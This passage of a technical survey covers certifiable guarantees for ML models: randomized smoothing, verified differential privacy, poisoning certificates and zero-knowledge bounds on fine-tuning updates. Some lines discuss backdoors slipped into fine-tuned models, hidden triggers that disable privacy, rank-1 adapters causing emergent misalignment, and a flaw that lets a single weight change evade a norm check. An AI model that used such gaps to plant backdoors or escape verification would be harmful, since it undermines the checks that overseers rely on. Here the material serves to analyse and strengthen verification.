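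*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate is valid if σ stays constant within the certified radius. A second smoothed network chooses σ, and its own certificate gives a radius within which that choice stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, the reported relative gains over earlier methods that vary σ are 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, with about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. When σ varies in this way, the largest radius in a published list indicates only the largest σ in use.

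### What the guarantee costs

The most obvious drawback is the amount of computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a newer processor. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 samples would take about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images would take 14 days. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict the radius instead of estimating it by sampling. The prediction was too high for 19% to 23% of test images, so a predicted radius is not a certificate.

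Classifying an image takes less computation than certifying it because it needs fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images. An attacker can increase that share without breaking the guarantee by moving images almost to the edge of their certified radius, where the winning label has only a narrow majority.

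The guarantee is also probabilistic. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a developer who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates. More samples can reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it.

The certificate covers the smoothed system, not the network inside it, so an attacker may still be able to fool the bare network with a tiny change. If the hospital certifies the smoothed version and then serves the bare network to save time, the clinic gets no guarantee. The two can also disagree on unaltered images. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that heavy noise shrinks the regions that some labels occupy, and that enough noise can make such a region vanish. A customer therefore needs evidence that the company adds the noise and takes the vote, but doesn't need to know how it trained the classifier.

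## Privacy and poisoning guarantees, where the training procedure is part of the claim

Some guarantees concern what training would have produced from different data. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained network. A poisoning certificate shows that nobody could have changed a prediction by slightly altering the training data. Unlike robustness proofs, both are claims about the training procedure, so the developer has to say something about how the network was trained.

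### What differential privacy promises

Let A be a training algorithm that makes random choices, so that the same data can produce different networks. A is differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for every set O of possible networks,

P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P(A(D′) is in O) + δ

ε_DP limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. (ε_DP has nothing to do with the perturbation radius ε.) If ε_DP = 0.55, then e^0.55 = 1.73, so an outcome with a 10% probability without a patient's scan can have a probability of at most 17.3%, plus δ, with it.

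Inspecting one finished network cannot establish that its training algorithm was differentially private. Suppose a hospital releases a weights file W. Two different algorithms could have produced it. The first ignores its data and always returns W, so it is perfectly private, with ε_DP = 0 and δ = 0. The second returns W if a certain patient's scan is in the data and a different file if it isn't, which violates differential privacy for every ε_DP and every δ below 1.

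An auditor who can run the training algorithm many times can attack the resulting models and measure how much they leak. This gives only a lower limit on the privacy loss, because a better attack might exist. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that measured a loss of 1.6 where the theoretical upper limit was 8.

A dishonest developer can defeat such tests. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that a training service can contain a hidden trigger that switches off the privacy protection. A digital signature protects the trigger, so an auditor without the signing key cannot feasibly find it through queries. They conclude that auditors must check the training as it happens.

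### How DP-SGD limits each record's influence

DP-SGD, the most common method of private training, changes ordinary gradient descent in two places. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick each record for the batch at random, with probability q.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, which is the list of weight changes that this record calls for.
3. Clip the gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
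4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation s × C to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Suppose that C = 1 and that two records have gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so it stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). Removing any one record changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1. If the noise multiplier s is 1, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 1, so it's hard to tell from the noisy sum whether that record was included.

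An observer of the final network has the accumulated effect of all the steps to work with, so the developer has to calculate a total privacy loss. If there are many steps and each uses a small share of the data, a standard approximation for the total is

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/s²) − 1))

where T is the number of steps. Working out whether a record was in the data is then about as hard as looking at one random number and deciding whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. At μ = 1.31 and even odds, the best possible guess is right 74% of the time. In the other notation, this is an ε_DP of about 6.0 at δ = 0.00001.

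### One total for many settings

Very different training runs can have the same total:

| Sampling rate q | Steps T | Noise multiplier s | Total μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 2 | 1.31 |

A developer can therefore replace the premise "We used q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and s = 1" with "Our settings give a total of at most 1.31". The second statement follows from the first and is enough for the guarantee, but a reader can't recover the settings from it. The reader also can't learn anything about the clipping limit or the learning rate from the total, because neither appears in the formula.

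A reader who already knows some of the settings can learn more from the total. For example, someone who knows q = 0.01 and s = 1 can solve the formula for T and get 10,000. The developer can prevent this by rounding the total up, since a network with a total of 1.31 also satisfies "at most 2".

The choice of δ can also reveal the size of the training set. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention that developers often set δ to 1 divided by the number of records. If the hospital publishes δ = 0.0000207, a reader will guess that it trained on about 48,300 patients. A round number such as 0.00001 avoids this but makes ε_DP slightly larger.

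Ordinary gradient descent has no finite ε_DP that anyone can prove in this way, so a developer who publishes a total ε_DP also reveals that its training limited each record's influence and added noise. Most readers will assume the developer used DP-SGD, although other private methods exist.

### Proving that the private run took place

The total privacy loss calculated for a training run means little if the developer never added the noise. Developers have an incentive to leave the noise out, because private training usually reduces accuracy. Bugs in the clipping or the noise are also hard to notice. Confidential-DPproof lets a developer prove to an auditor that it ran DP-SGD correctly, using a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run.

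The developer first commits to its data, then chooses the random seed jointly with an auditor. The developer commits to a secret number k, the auditor sends a random number r, and the seed is their bitwise XOR, so k = 0110 and r = 1010 give 1100. If the developer could choose the seed alone, it could train many times and keep the run whose noise reduced accuracy least. The developer keeps k secret because an auditor who knew the seed could work out the noise and subtract it. Finally, the developer trains the network and proves for every step that it sampled the batch, clipped the gradients, added the noise and updated the weights as agreed.

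The training data, weights, intermediate updates and random numbers stay hidden. But the auditor has to know the batch size, noise multiplier, clipping limit, learning rate, number of steps and loss function, because these are part of the program whose execution the developer proves. So the auditor learns more than the privacy guarantee requires, such as the learning rate, which has no effect on μ. The patients' group needs only ε_DP and δ if it trusts the auditor.

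Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy and a certified ε_DP of 0.55 in about 100 hours. Stopping after 4 hours gave 80% accuracy and an ε_DP of 0.18. The classifier was a logistic regression, a very simple model, applied to features from a network trained on public images. The proof covers only the logistic regression.

With 8,192 features, proving one record's clipped gradient takes about 3.1 seconds. At that speed, proving the gradients for a larger run with 50,000 records, q = 0.01 and T = 10,000 would take around six months, since each batch has about 500 records.

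Some premises remain outside the proof. The auditor has to accept the mathematics that turns the settings into ε_DP. That mathematics assumes that each record enters each batch independently, but the implementation shuffles the data and cuts it into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues write that their protocol could sample records independently with negligible overhead. They also note that the proof starts from the committed data. If somebody had copied one patient's details into other patients' records beforehand, clipping each record separately would no longer limit that patient's influence as promised.

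In this protocol, only the auditor who took part can check the result. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that anyone can check. The new protocol produces a proof for each step and folds the proofs into one certificate of 3 to 4 kilobytes, which takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to verify however many steps the run had. According to the paper, the older protocol's proof grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a developer who wanted to hide that number would also have had to hide the proof's size. The clipping limit is still public in VeriDP.

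### Leaving the optimiser out of the premise

For some models, a developer can prove privacy without showing how it searched for the weights. Bell and colleagues do this for convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but deep networks don't.

The algorithm divides the data into parts, with half of the records in the first, a quarter in the second and so on. For 60,000 records this gives 16 rounds. In each round, the developer looks for weights that fit the current part well, with a penalty for moving far from the previous round's weights, and then adds noise. The penalty makes the loss rise steeply around its lowest point, so changing one record can shift that point only a little.

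The proof has to show that the developer got close to the minimum, and it is enough that the gradient at the point it reached is smaller than a stated limit. This premise is the same whether the developer used SGD, Adam or an unpublished optimiser, and however many steps it took. Someone still has to verify the noise and the gradient, but they don't need to check the optimiser's steps.

This also makes verification faster. On data about the size of MNIST, it took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach. As with Confidential-DPproof, the tested version doesn't allow public verification, although the theory does.

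### Recognising private training from the weights

An auditor who has only the weights can't establish that training was private, but may be able to make a good guess. Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning Models*, trained 160,000 small image classifiers, half of them with differential privacy. Half of the networks had a single hidden layer and half were convolutional. They then used a metamodel to predict whether each network's training was private or ordinary from summary statistics of each layer's weights.

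The metamodel was right 99.5% to 99.8% of the time when the test networks had the same architecture and training dataset as the networks it was trained on. Its accuracy fell to between 71% and 88% when it was trained on networks with one architecture and tested on networks with the other.

An auditor with a suitable collection of networks would therefore learn almost nothing from the premise "We used private training." If both kinds of training were equally likely beforehand, 99.8% accuracy leaves 0.02 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If the auditor's collection has the wrong architecture, between 0.5 and 0.9 bits remain.

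Even without the weights, using only accuracy and loss on the training and test data, the metamodel was right 70% to 76% of the time for the networks with one hidden layer and 84% to 88% for the convolutional ones, probably because private training makes networks less accurate. This works much less well across datasets, where low accuracy may just mean that the images are difficult.

These results look better than they would in practice, because half of the networks in the experiment were private. Suppose that 5% of the models an auditor sees are private and that the metamodel is right 88% of the time for both kinds. When it reports private training, the chance that it is right is

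(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12) = 28%

The metamodel built by Jiménez López and colleagues detects the typical effects of clipping and noise. This isn't enough to certify that a model is differentially private, though they suggest third parties could use the method to do so. A developer who tried fifty seeds and kept the best model would leave the same effects in the weights, but the stated guarantee wouldn't hold. The method also doesn't estimate ε_DP. The networks studied were tiny, and the researchers leave attention-based models, which include today's language models, to future work.

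### Certificates against altered training data

Suppose someone could have changed each pixel in the hospital's scans by a tiny amount before training. The hospital wants to show that this can't have affected a particular diagnosis. Checking the finished network isn't enough, because other scans could have produced a different network.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, give the first method that proves this with certainty for changes to the training data and the test input together. Let y be the correct label for an input x. The claim is that

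for every allowed dataset D′ and every allowed input x′, the network A(D′) gives x′ the label y

The training algorithm A is part of the guarantee. Changing the learning rate or the number of steps changes A, and therefore what the developer has to prove.

FullCert applies interval bounds to training. It starts with lower and upper bounds on every pixel of every training image, then calculates the resulting bounds on the outputs, loss, gradients and updated weights. After the last training step, the weight bounds contain every network an attacker could have produced by changing the images within their pixel bounds. If all the networks within the weight bounds give the correct label, the prediction is safe.

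A model with one weight w and one training value x shows where this becomes difficult. Each training step moves the weight halfway towards the data:

new w = w − 0.5 × (w − x)

The weight w starts at 1, x is 2, and an attacker can change x by up to 0.1. After one step, w is between 1.45 and 1.55. In the second step, w − x is between −0.65 and −0.35. Interval arithmetic treats w and w − x as if they could vary independently, so it puts the new weight between 1.625 and 1.875, which is wider than the true range of 1.675 to 1.825. After ten steps, the interval extends 5.67 in each direction, though the attacker can't move the weight by more than 0.1.

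Lorenz and colleagues prove that the intervals for the weights always grow in this way, so short training runs are easier to certify. Such a certificate is therefore some evidence that the run was short. Publishing the intervals would reveal more. In the one-weight model, the interval extends 0.1 × (1.5^T − 1) in each direction after T steps, so a reader who knows the update rule and sees 0.2375 can work out that T = 3. The reader cannot do this calculation if the developer publishes only the certified labels.

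The experiments are small. On Two-Moons, a set of points in the plane that form two interlocking half circles, a three-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 75% when an attacker could move every coordinate of the training and test points by 0.001. On the 1s and 7s from MNIST, certified accuracy was 60% at a perturbation radius of 0.0001, compared with 50% for guessing.

Results improved when the researchers first trained the network briefly on 100 samples that the attacker couldn't alter. The proof then also assumes that those 100 samples were clean, which is a premise about the training process.

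### Tighter bounds and longer waits

The bounds in the one-weight model are too wide because interval arithmetic ignores that w appears twice in the update. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) avoids this by treating each training step as one optimisation problem. For every weight, a solver finds the smallest and largest values the weight could have after the step. In the one-weight model, this gives the true range of 1.675 to 1.825 after two steps, and the range never extends more than 0.1 in either direction.

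For real networks the method isn't exact over a whole run, because between steps it keeps only the range of each weight and discards how the weights depend on each other. An earlier version, *BiCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), includes a comparison on Two-Moons. The figures are certified accuracies in percent, and the radius applies to the training data.

| Method | Radius 0.0001 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 |
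| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FullCert | 83.9 | 82.2 | 71.5 |
| Sosnin and colleagues | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.9 |
| BiCert | 83.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 |

Sosnin and colleagues (2025) present the method in the middle row in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, and have also tried it on medical images and autonomous driving data. The tighter bounds make no difference at small radii but a large difference at a radius of 0.01.

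BiCert's bounds take far longer to compute than FullCert's. At radius 0.01, BiCert's first pass through the data took 9 seconds and the tenth took almost three and a half hours. FullCert trained a two-layer network on Two-Moons for 100 passes in 7.6 seconds. Neither method is close to working for a network of commercial size.

Knowing which certifier a developer used also gives hints about training. BiCert uses the margin loss because a solver can represent it exactly, while other losses need an approximation. A reader who learns that a developer used BiCert will suspect that the model is a very small ReLU network trained with a margin loss.

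Privacy and poisoning guarantees can come from the same analysis. *Abstract Gradient Training* bounds the weights that training can reach when someone alters, removes or adds data, and derives certificates for poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy from those bounds. It certifies "a given model and training procedure", so the procedure is still a premise.

### What a developer can leave out

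A differential privacy theorem holds for every dataset, so the developer doesn't have to describe its data, except perhaps for the number of records, which may affect q or δ. A poisoning certificate applies to one dataset and altered versions of it, so whoever checks the certificate needs either that dataset or a commitment to it, along with a proof that the calculation used the committed data.

A developer can also hide the training settings more easily with a privacy guarantee, because μ summarises them in one number. Poisoning certificates have no such summary, and a checker needs the learning rate, the order of the batches and even the starting weights to repeat the calculation. The developer can let an auditor do this and publish only the result, which keeps the settings hidden from everyone else.

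The developer could also describe the training procedure less precisely and accept a weaker theorem. Suppose the developer states only that it clipped gradients at C, used a learning rate of at most η and took at most T steps from fixed starting weights. Each step then moves the weights by at most ηC, so the weights trained on any two datasets are at most 2TηC apart. With C = 1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 after ten steps, which might be useful for a small model, but it grows to 200 after 10,000 steps, which is too large to be useful.

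The developer must state that its training procedure belongs to a class for which the theorem holds. Saying "We used a procedure with an ε_DP of 0.55" only restates the theorem's conclusion. Someone has to check what the developer did against the theorem's conditions, such as clipping and adding noise at every step.

The developer can reveal less by naming a wider class of training methods. For example, it could say that it used one of three private methods without saying which. If a reader considers the three equally likely, this withholds log2(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. The reader still learns that training was private, but a hospital that wants to reassure its patients usually wants to announce that anyway.

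## Fine-tuned models certified against a base model

Many developers fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own data. A hospital might fine-tune a public language model to draft discharge letters. A clinic that trusts the original model then wants to know how much the new one differs from it. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a certificate. The provider of the base model and the developer each publish a commitment to their weights, and the developer proves that the difference between the two sets stays within a limit. The limit can apply to the update's overall size (its norm), its rank, or the number of changed weights.

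These premises are all about the weights, so the hospital doesn't have to say how it ran the fine-tuning or what data it used. But each kind of limit matches a common fine-tuning method, which is partly why Shang and Chen chose these limits. A limit that closely fits the update therefore suggests which method the hospital used. The certificate also names the base model, which the patients' group may not have known.

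### LoRA and the rank of an update

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves each original weight matrix W0 frozen, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product:

W* = W0 + AB

If W0 has 768 rows and 768 columns, A can have 8 columns and B can have 8 rows. Training then adjusts 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Every row of AB is a combination of the eight rows of B, so AB has rank at most 8. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 589,824 weights separately and almost always produces an update of much higher rank. An update of rank at most 8 is therefore strong evidence of LoRA, but not proof, because a developer could adjust all the weights and then replace the update with the closest matrix of rank 8.

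The rank limit of 8 is informative too. Shang and Chen give 4, 8, 16 and 32 as the typical ranks for LoRA and advise setting the limit at the rank used in training or slightly above it. Suppose the patients' group considers five possibilities equally likely: ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRA at each of those four ranks. "Rank at most 8" leaves only LoRA at ranks 4 and 8, so the added disclosure is log2(5) − log2(2) = 1.32 bits.

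### Checking the rank at one random point

The rank protocol turns each matrix into a polynomial whose coefficients are the matrix's entries. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, multiplies XⁱYʲ. An update with rows [1, 2] and [2, 4] becomes 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY. Its second row is twice the first, so it has rank 1, and the polynomial splits into a part in X and a part in Y:

1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y)

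An update of rank r is a sum of r such products. The protocol uses this as follows:

1. The developer commits to the polynomials of the base matrix and the fine-tuned matrix, and to r pairs of factors.
2. The verifier picks random values x and y.
3. The developer reveals the value of every polynomial there and proves that each value matches its commitment.
4. The verifier checks that the fine-tuned value minus the base value equals the sum of the r products.

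At x = 3 and y = 5, both sides of the example equal 77. If the last entry of the update were 5 instead of 4, the left side would be 92. The developer committed to the factors before seeing the point, so it can't adjust them to fit. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a tiny fraction of points. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, Shang and Chen put the chance of an update with too high a rank passing at less than 2⁻²⁴³.

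In a test of the protocol on GPT-2, a small and fairly old language model, all 48 attention blocks passed at rank 8 and failed at rank 4, and the proof took up 1.7 MB in total. The software only simulated the polynomial commitments, so the test supports the arithmetic of the rank check but provides little evidence about the security of a real proof or the total resources it would need. Layers labelled as not using LoRA also show some unexplained change, although LoRA should leave them frozen.

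The check is exact, so rounding can make it fail. If the developer adds AB to W0 and rounds the sum to serving precision, the rounding errors have high rank, and the rounded weights would fail at rank 8. The developer can commit to the unrounded sum, but then the certificate covers a slightly different network from the one that runs.

### What the revealed values give away

Step 3 discloses more than the rank, because the value of the fine-tuned polynomial at a random point works like a checksum for the whole matrix. If a clinic suspects that the hospital's model is a renamed public model, it can download the public model, calculate its polynomial at the same point and compare the two values. A mismatch rules the guess out, and a match confirms it with near certainty.

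The protocol, as described, is therefore not fully zero-knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the weights must be able to imitate a zero-knowledge proof convincingly. Shang and Chen imitate it with random factors, but these produce a random value instead of the true one, so anyone who guessed the right weights could tell the difference. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a hiding commitment as one that reveals nothing about a polynomial "beyond opened evaluations", but an opened evaluation is all the clinic needs here.

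A single value can only confirm an exact guess. Someone who fine-tuned the same base model on nearly the same data would get an unrelated number and wouldn't learn how close their guess was. One proof is therefore nearly harmless for a model trained on private records.

Releasing many proofs is riskier than releasing one. Each factor for a 768 by 768 matrix has 768 coefficients, so its values at 768 different points determine it. A developer who answered 768 requests with the same factors would reveal the entire update. Choosing new factors each time greatly slows the leak, because each proof then yields only one equation about the update. It is better to keep all the values hidden and prove the equation in step 4 in zero knowledge, although this requires somewhat more computation.

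### Finding the exact rank in ten requests

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof leaks information if the verifier can keep asking for proofs at different rank limits. A 768 by 768 matrix has a rank between 0 and 768, and each request can halve the remaining range. If the true rank is 8, requests at 384, 192, 96, 48, 24 and 12 all succeed. A request at 6 fails, requests at 9 and 8 succeed, and a request at 7 fails, so after ten requests the verifier knows that the rank is 8.

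Someone who expects one of the usual LoRA ranks can identify the exact rank from two results, success at rank 8 and failure at rank 4, which Shang and Chen report for GPT-2. In the example with five possible ranks, this removes all 2.32 bits of uncertainty.

A failure to prove a statement is weaker evidence than a proof, because a developer can refuse to prove a true statement but can't prove a false one. If the hospital refuses only the requests it can't satisfy, its refusals are as informative as its proofs. It can protect itself by choosing one limit in advance and refusing every other request, including those it could satisfy.

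The verifier can find the number of changed weights in the same matrix with at most 20 requests, and can narrow the norm to about a thousandth of its starting range with ten. Separate requests for each matrix also reveal which matrices have adapters, since a matrix that passes at rank 0 hasn't changed. Using one limit for all the matrices avoids this.

### Raising the limit to 64

The statement "rank at most 64" follows from "rank at most 8" and reveals less. In the example, it rules out only ordinary fine-tuning, so the added disclosure falls from 1.32 bits to log2(5) − log2(4) = 0.32 bits. It still points to LoRA, because 64 is far below 768. To hide the use of LoRA, the hospital would need a limit close to 768, and at 768 the statement is true of every possible update.

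A proof at limit 64 contains 64 pairs of factors, but a rank-8 update needs only eight. If the developer fills the other 56 with zeros, the values revealed for them in step 3 are also zeros, and the verifier can count them to infer the update's rank. The developer can prevent this by mixing the eight real pairs with the spare ones before committing, which doesn't change their sum.

Raising the rank limit from 8 to 64 makes the proof about eight times longer and permits a much richer update. A matrix of this size and rank r has r × (1,536 − r) independent numbers, which is 12,224 at rank 8 and 94,208 at rank 64. The latter is 16% of the number in an unrestricted update. Shang and Chen describe an attack in which a fine-tuning service promises an update of rank 4 but inserts a backdoor that needs rank 20. That backdoor would exceed a limit of 8 but fall within a limit of 64.

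The loss of protection is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because even a very low rank leaves room for serious harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter produced emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The paper questions how robust that effect is, but its own settings show how little a rank limit restricts the size of an update. Its rank-1 adapter uses a scaling factor of 256, and its rank-32 adapters use 64. Standard LoRA multiplies the update by this factor divided by the rank, which would be 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapters.

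### A norm test that misses oversized updates

A limit on the norm would cover this gap. The norm here is the Euclidean length of the list of weight changes. To test it, Shang and Chen give each change a random plus or minus sign and add them up. If many weights change by similar amounts, the sum, called a projection, behaves like a normally distributed number whose standard deviation is the norm. The developer calculates m projections and proves in zero knowledge that none is larger than

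threshold = limit × √(2 ln(2m/δ))

where δ caps the chance that an honest update fails. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, the square root is √(2 ln 16,000) = 4.4, so every projection may be up to 4.4 times the limit.

Suppose an update is 1.5 times too large. A projection then has to reach 4.4/1.5 = 2.93 standard deviations to cross the threshold, which happens 0.34% of the time. The chance that at least one of 40 projections crosses it is 1 − 0.9966⁴⁰, or about 13%. Shang and Chen report a detection rate of 99.6%.

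The mistake is in the proof, which cites an inequality that gives an upper limit on the chance that a projection is *larger* than some value, but uses the same expression as an upper limit on the chance that it is *smaller*. With these settings, the proof implies that an update 1.35 times too large keeps any one projection below the threshold at most 1% of the time, when the true figure is 99.9%.

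When a change is spread over many weights, the same 40 projections would detect an update of twice the limit about 68% of the time and one of three times the limit 99.8% of the time. For such changes, a customer could read the certificate as a limit roughly three times looser than stated. But if only one weight changes, every projection equals that change or its negative, so an attacker can move one weight by 4.4 times the limit with no risk of detection.

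Averaging the squares of the projections would work better, because the average estimates the squared norm. Suppose the verifier rejects an update if the average exceeds 1.6 times the squared limit. With 40 projections, this would catch about 91% of spread-out updates that are 1.5 times the limit and reject about 1% of honest updates exactly at the limit. For a change to a single weight, the average is exact. The developer would have to prove a bound on a sum of squares, but could do so without revealing anything more about training.

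The norm limit can itself reveal details of the fine-tuning. Shang and Chen suggest setting it at two to three times the norm of a normal update. They mention that one can estimate that norm from the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the dataset. A reader who sees a limit of 6 may guess that the real norm is between 2 and 3 and work backwards to the learning rate. Rounding the limit up avoids this, as it does with a privacy total.

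### Counting changed weights

The number of changed weights can distinguish fine-tuning methods that the rank of the change alone can't. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left more than 70% of the weights at their initial values. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed most of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the sparse changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and had almost full rank. In one model, 72% of the weights never received an update, and another 8% received updates that cancelled out.

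| Fine-tuning method | Rank of the update | Weights changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA at rank 8 | At most 8 | Nearly all in the matrices with adapters |
| Supervised, all weights trainable | Usually close to full | Most |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights trainable | Almost full | Under 30% |

A certificate that at most 30% of the weights changed would therefore suggest reinforcement learning. Readers can infer even more from some exact limits. Prefix tuning trains a few extra vectors that the model reads before its input, and Shang and Chen set its limit at the number of vectors times the number of entries in each. If each vector has 768 entries and the hospital publishes a limit of 7,680, a reader will conclude that the hospital trained ten vectors. A limit of 10,000 would make this much less obvious.

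To prove such a limit, the developer commits to a list of changes with at most k nonzero entries. The verifier chooses a random multiplier for each weight, and the developer proves that the listed changes and the real ones have the same weighted sum. For example, if the real changes are (0, 5, 0, 2) and the developer lists (0, 5, 0, 0), the multipliers (3, 1, 4, 6) give sums of 17 and 5. The actual calculation uses numbers from a very large finite range, so the verifier almost always detects an omission.

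These proofs are 3 to 5 KB for k = 100 but grow with k. Thirty per cent of a 768 by 768 matrix is about 177,000 weights, so the method suits prefix tuning much better than reinforcement learning.

### Does a short proof require a stated structure?

Shang and Chen argue that developers must name a structure in their updates, such as low rank. They state a theorem that if an update may change a fixed fraction of the weights in any way, a proof for it must be about as long as the model. If this applied to all proofs, a developer who wanted a short certificate would have to disclose something about the form of its update.

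The theorem covers only proofs that are secure against a cheater with unlimited computing power. Liao and colleagues distinguish these from arguments, which are secure only against cheaters with realistic computing power. Most practical systems, including Shang and Chen's, are arguments.

The theorem's proof also has gaps. It relies on a problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits. Alice sends Bob one message, and he has to decide whether the strings differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. The paper states that the message's length must be proportional to n. *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance* (Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2008) proves this for a much harder case, where the two distances lie just below and just above n/2. For distances that differ by a constant factor, such as t and 3t, it mentions a method whose message length doesn't depend on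 the distance.

*One-Sided Error Communication Complexity of Gap Hamming Distance* (Klenin and Kozachinskiy, 2018) gives the upper limit as a constant times t²/(3t − t)², where the fraction equals 1/4. It also shows that a long message is necessary if Bob may make mistakes only about distant strings. That result would suit a system where honest proofs always pass. But the argument would still fail, because one person has to run the prover, which needs both sets of weights, and each person has only one set. In the formal model, the verifier can even see both sets, so it can count the differences without a proof.

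Shang and Chen's comparison shows that short proofs don't need such a structure. Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, produced a 192-byte proof of the norm bound. Each block took about 11 hours to prove, so proving 48 blocks in sequence would take 22 days. Shang and Chen report that their own protocols take 8.2 minutes for a whole model with seven billion parameters.

A developer therefore names a structure to save computing time. With enough computing power, the developer could use a general-purpose proof system to prove a vaguer statement, such as "the rank is at most 64 or the norm is below the limit", without revealing which part is true.

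### From a small update to a claim about behaviour

Shang and Chen acknowledge that limiting the update guarantees very little about what the model does. The toy network with score 3x1 − 2x2 gives the input (0.5, 0.2) a score of 1.1 and the label A. Changing the weight 3 to 0.5 is a rank-1 update that affects only one weight, but it lowers the score to −0.15 and changes the label to B.

A rank-8 update to a 768 by 768 matrix has no effect on inputs in at least 760 of 768 independent directions, though real inputs usually have some component in the other eight. A limit on the update's norm bounds how far each layer's output can move for an input of a given length. Lipschitz bounds for the later layers extend this to the final output, but for ordinary language models those bounds are far too large to be useful.

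Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead start from a required behaviour, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, and search for the largest region of weights around the base model in which every network meets that requirement. In the toy network, if neither weight moves by more than 1.5, the score is at least 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.05, so the label stays A for every update within those limits. For real networks, the paper uses bounds similar to interval bounds and allows for a small chance of error because it tests the requirement on a finite sample.

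Once the region is known, the developer can fine-tune in any way and then move the new weights to the nearest point inside it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the fine-tuning algorithm or data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, hate speech detection and adaptation to several languages. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where loose interval bounds in deep networks limit the size of the region.

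The premise "The new weights lie in the certified region" reveals almost nothing about the fine-tuning method. If the region is a box, an auditor with the weights might still find evidence of the method, because moving weights back into the box leaves some of them exactly on its edge.

In principle, a developer could combine such a region with a sound norm certificate. If the region is a box that allows each weight to move by a distance a, any update with norm at most a stays inside it. But this limit excludes most of the updates the box allows. Moving all 589,824 weights of a matrix by a gives an update with norm 768a, which is still inside the box but 768 times over the limit. Proving directly that each weight stays within its allowed range avoids this problem but takes more computation.

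### Certificates for the fine-tuning run

Other systems prove that the developer carried out a particular fine-tuning procedure. Liao and colleagues prove that each calculation in a LoRA run was done correctly, including the gradients and the weight updates, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The weights and data stay hidden, but the proof explicitly discloses that the developer used LoRA.

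Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, present a way to prove that a model came from a public starting point through a declared training program and a committed dataset. The public part of the statement includes the loss, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the LoRA ranks, so a reader learns most of the recipe. They report 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per training step, which would be 5 to 9 hours for 1,000 steps, and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB. These figures come from a preprint and need independent confirmation. The method replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the model's predictions of text slightly worse.

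In return, the certificate can show that the developer used only the committed data and kept to agreed quotas for each source, which a limit on the size or rank of the update can't show. If the clinic only needs to know that the hospital's model stayed close to an approved base, the limit is enough and the recipe can stay private. If the patients' group wants to know whose records went into the model, the hospital has to make some claim about the training run, though it could keep the optimiser and learning rate as hidden inputs to the proof.

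## Filtered pretraining data and other claims about training history

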